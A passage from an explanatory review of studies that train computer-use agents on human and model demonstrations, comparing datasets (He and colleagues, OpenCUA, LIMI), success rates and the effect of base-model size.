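The larger datasets lowered the average on the other tests, but the datasets differ in their tasks, tools and demonstrators as well as their size. To show that less data is better, Xiao and colleagues would have had to train on different numbers of sessions from the same source, for example 78 and 780. Their results support the narrower claim that a few well-matched sessions from a strong model can be more useful than thousands of poorly matched ones.

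### Human routes and model actions

For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows computers in a single day. The recordings contained screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes but no reasoning, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a plausible thought for each step. They then showed Claude the situation at every step and collected nine alternative actions for each. The final dataset has about 27,000 examples, and a person chose the action in one of every ten.

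They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read screenshots, on several versions of this data. The test had 141 Windows tasks.

| Training data | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9 |
| 312 human trajectories with Claude's thoughts | 17.2 |
| 3,120 trajectories by Claude on the same tasks | 26.2 |
| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 by Claude | 26.9 |
| 312 human trajectories with nine extra actions per step | 36.0 |
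| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself* | 32.6 |

The human data alone hardly helped. Adding Claude's alternatives more than doubled the success rate, but it also produced ten times as many training examples, so comparing those two rows doesn't separate the effect of the data's source from the effect of its amount.

Direct distillation is a better comparison because it uses the same teacher and the same 312 tasks, with ten trajectories for each. The main difference is that Claude, rather than a person, chose the path. People reliably reached the goal, so Claude's alternative actions all started from states on a successful route. When Claude controlled the computer from beginning to end, its mistakes could build up. It completes only about a third of the test tasks, so many of its 3,120 trajectories may have been failures. Training only on its successful trajectories would show how much of the 10-point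 gap comes from the failures.

As in Xu and colleagues' relabelling experiment, a machine provided better training labels for states that people had reached. Here, though, nobody carried out Claude's alternatives, so some may not work.

The student completed about 51 tasks against its teacher's 46, a small lead that could be due to chance. The lead also depends on the step limit. When He and colleagues raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, the student's success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, because it often failed to detect that it had finished and went on to undo its work. More than 90% of the human recordings had at most 15 steps, so the data included few examples of the behaviour needed late in a long session.

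On Linux, which the training data did not include, success rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The test includes impossible tasks, and a model gets credit for those by giving up, which inflated the original model's total. On the possible tasks alone, success rose from 4.4% to 10.9%.

### Twenty-two thousand human recordings

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected human data on a much larger scale in *OpenCUA*. Their public dataset has 22,625 tasks recorded on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu Linux. The tasks average 18.6 steps and cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites.

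A model trained with plain BC on about 27,000 trajectories of screens and actions from these recordings completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. Adding reasoning written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and making other improvements to training raised this to 18.5% with a similar number of trajectories.

The added text may help for the same reason as the strategy labels in NetHack. A recorded click does not show what the person was trying to do, but written reasoning gives the learner a plan that connects one action to the next. Claude wrote this reasoning knowing which action came next, so it is a reconstruction of the person's thinking, not a record of it.

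Wang and colleagues also trained on demonstrations that contained human mistakes. A checking step compared the screens before and after each action and excluded wrong or redundant actions from the training targets. Those actions stayed in the history, so the model could still learn from the correction that followed. DART gives robots similar examples of recovery.

For each click, the researchers also used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move. A screenshot taken at the moment of the click would already show the pointer over the correct button, so a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is, which is the kind of misleading cue that De Haan and colleagues described.

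More data consistently improved results. Increasing the Ubuntu recordings from 3,000 to 10,000 raised the average result on three tests by 72% in relative terms, and increasing the Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125%. Success on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, was 9.8% with 7,000 Ubuntu recordings and 18.5% with 10,000 Ubuntu recordings plus 17,000 from the other systems. Recordings from one operating system evidently help on another. The extra recordings also added new tasks and applications, so, as in NetHack, the gains combine the effects of more data and broader coverage.

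The strongest model, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45.0% of the tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld. Its training data also included 8,000 trajectories produced by a system built on OpenAI's o3 model, so even this project's result cannot be attributed to human demonstrations alone. The table shows who supplied each part of the data.

| | Recorded tasks | Path through the task | Actions to imitate | Reasoning |
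|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 78 | GPT-5, with human feedback | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| He and colleagues | 312 | people | one in ten from people, the rest from Claude | Claude |
| Wang and colleagues, public dataset | 22,625 | people | people | Claude |

None of these studies trains an agent on human reasoning, because nobody recorded any. People could think aloud during a demonstration, but that would be slow and might change how they work.

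### What the base model contributes

The same demonstrations can have very different effects on different base models.

| Demonstrations | Base model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMI, 78 sessions | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | 17.0 | 34.3 |
| LIMI, 78 sessions | GLM-4.5, 355 billion | 45.1 | 73.5 |
| He and colleagues, 27,000 examples | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| He and colleagues, 27,000 examples | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9 | 36.0 |

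In He and colleagues' experiment, the small model gained 1.4 points and the large one gained 21.1. They compared attempts before and after training and found that the large model had become better at planning and at noticing its mistakes. Its knowledge of applications and the accuracy of its clicks had not clearly improved. The small model was weak in both, so better plans helped it less. With LIMI, the smaller model still scored lower on AgencyBench after fine-tuning than the larger one did before it.

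These findings agree with Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 result that a better base model helps more than further imitation data. Later work gives less support to their pessimism about imitation. Xiao and colleagues cite work on mathematical reasoning in which 817 selected examples raised accuracy by 45.8 percentage points, and He and colleagues trained a student model that roughly matched its teacher on Windows tasks. By then, both the base models and the data had changed. Gudibande and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters and mostly imitated finished answers, while the later datasets include the reasoning and intermediate steps. But the later successes are also closest to what the 2023 paper called local imitation, since each is largest on tasks that resemble the demonstrations.
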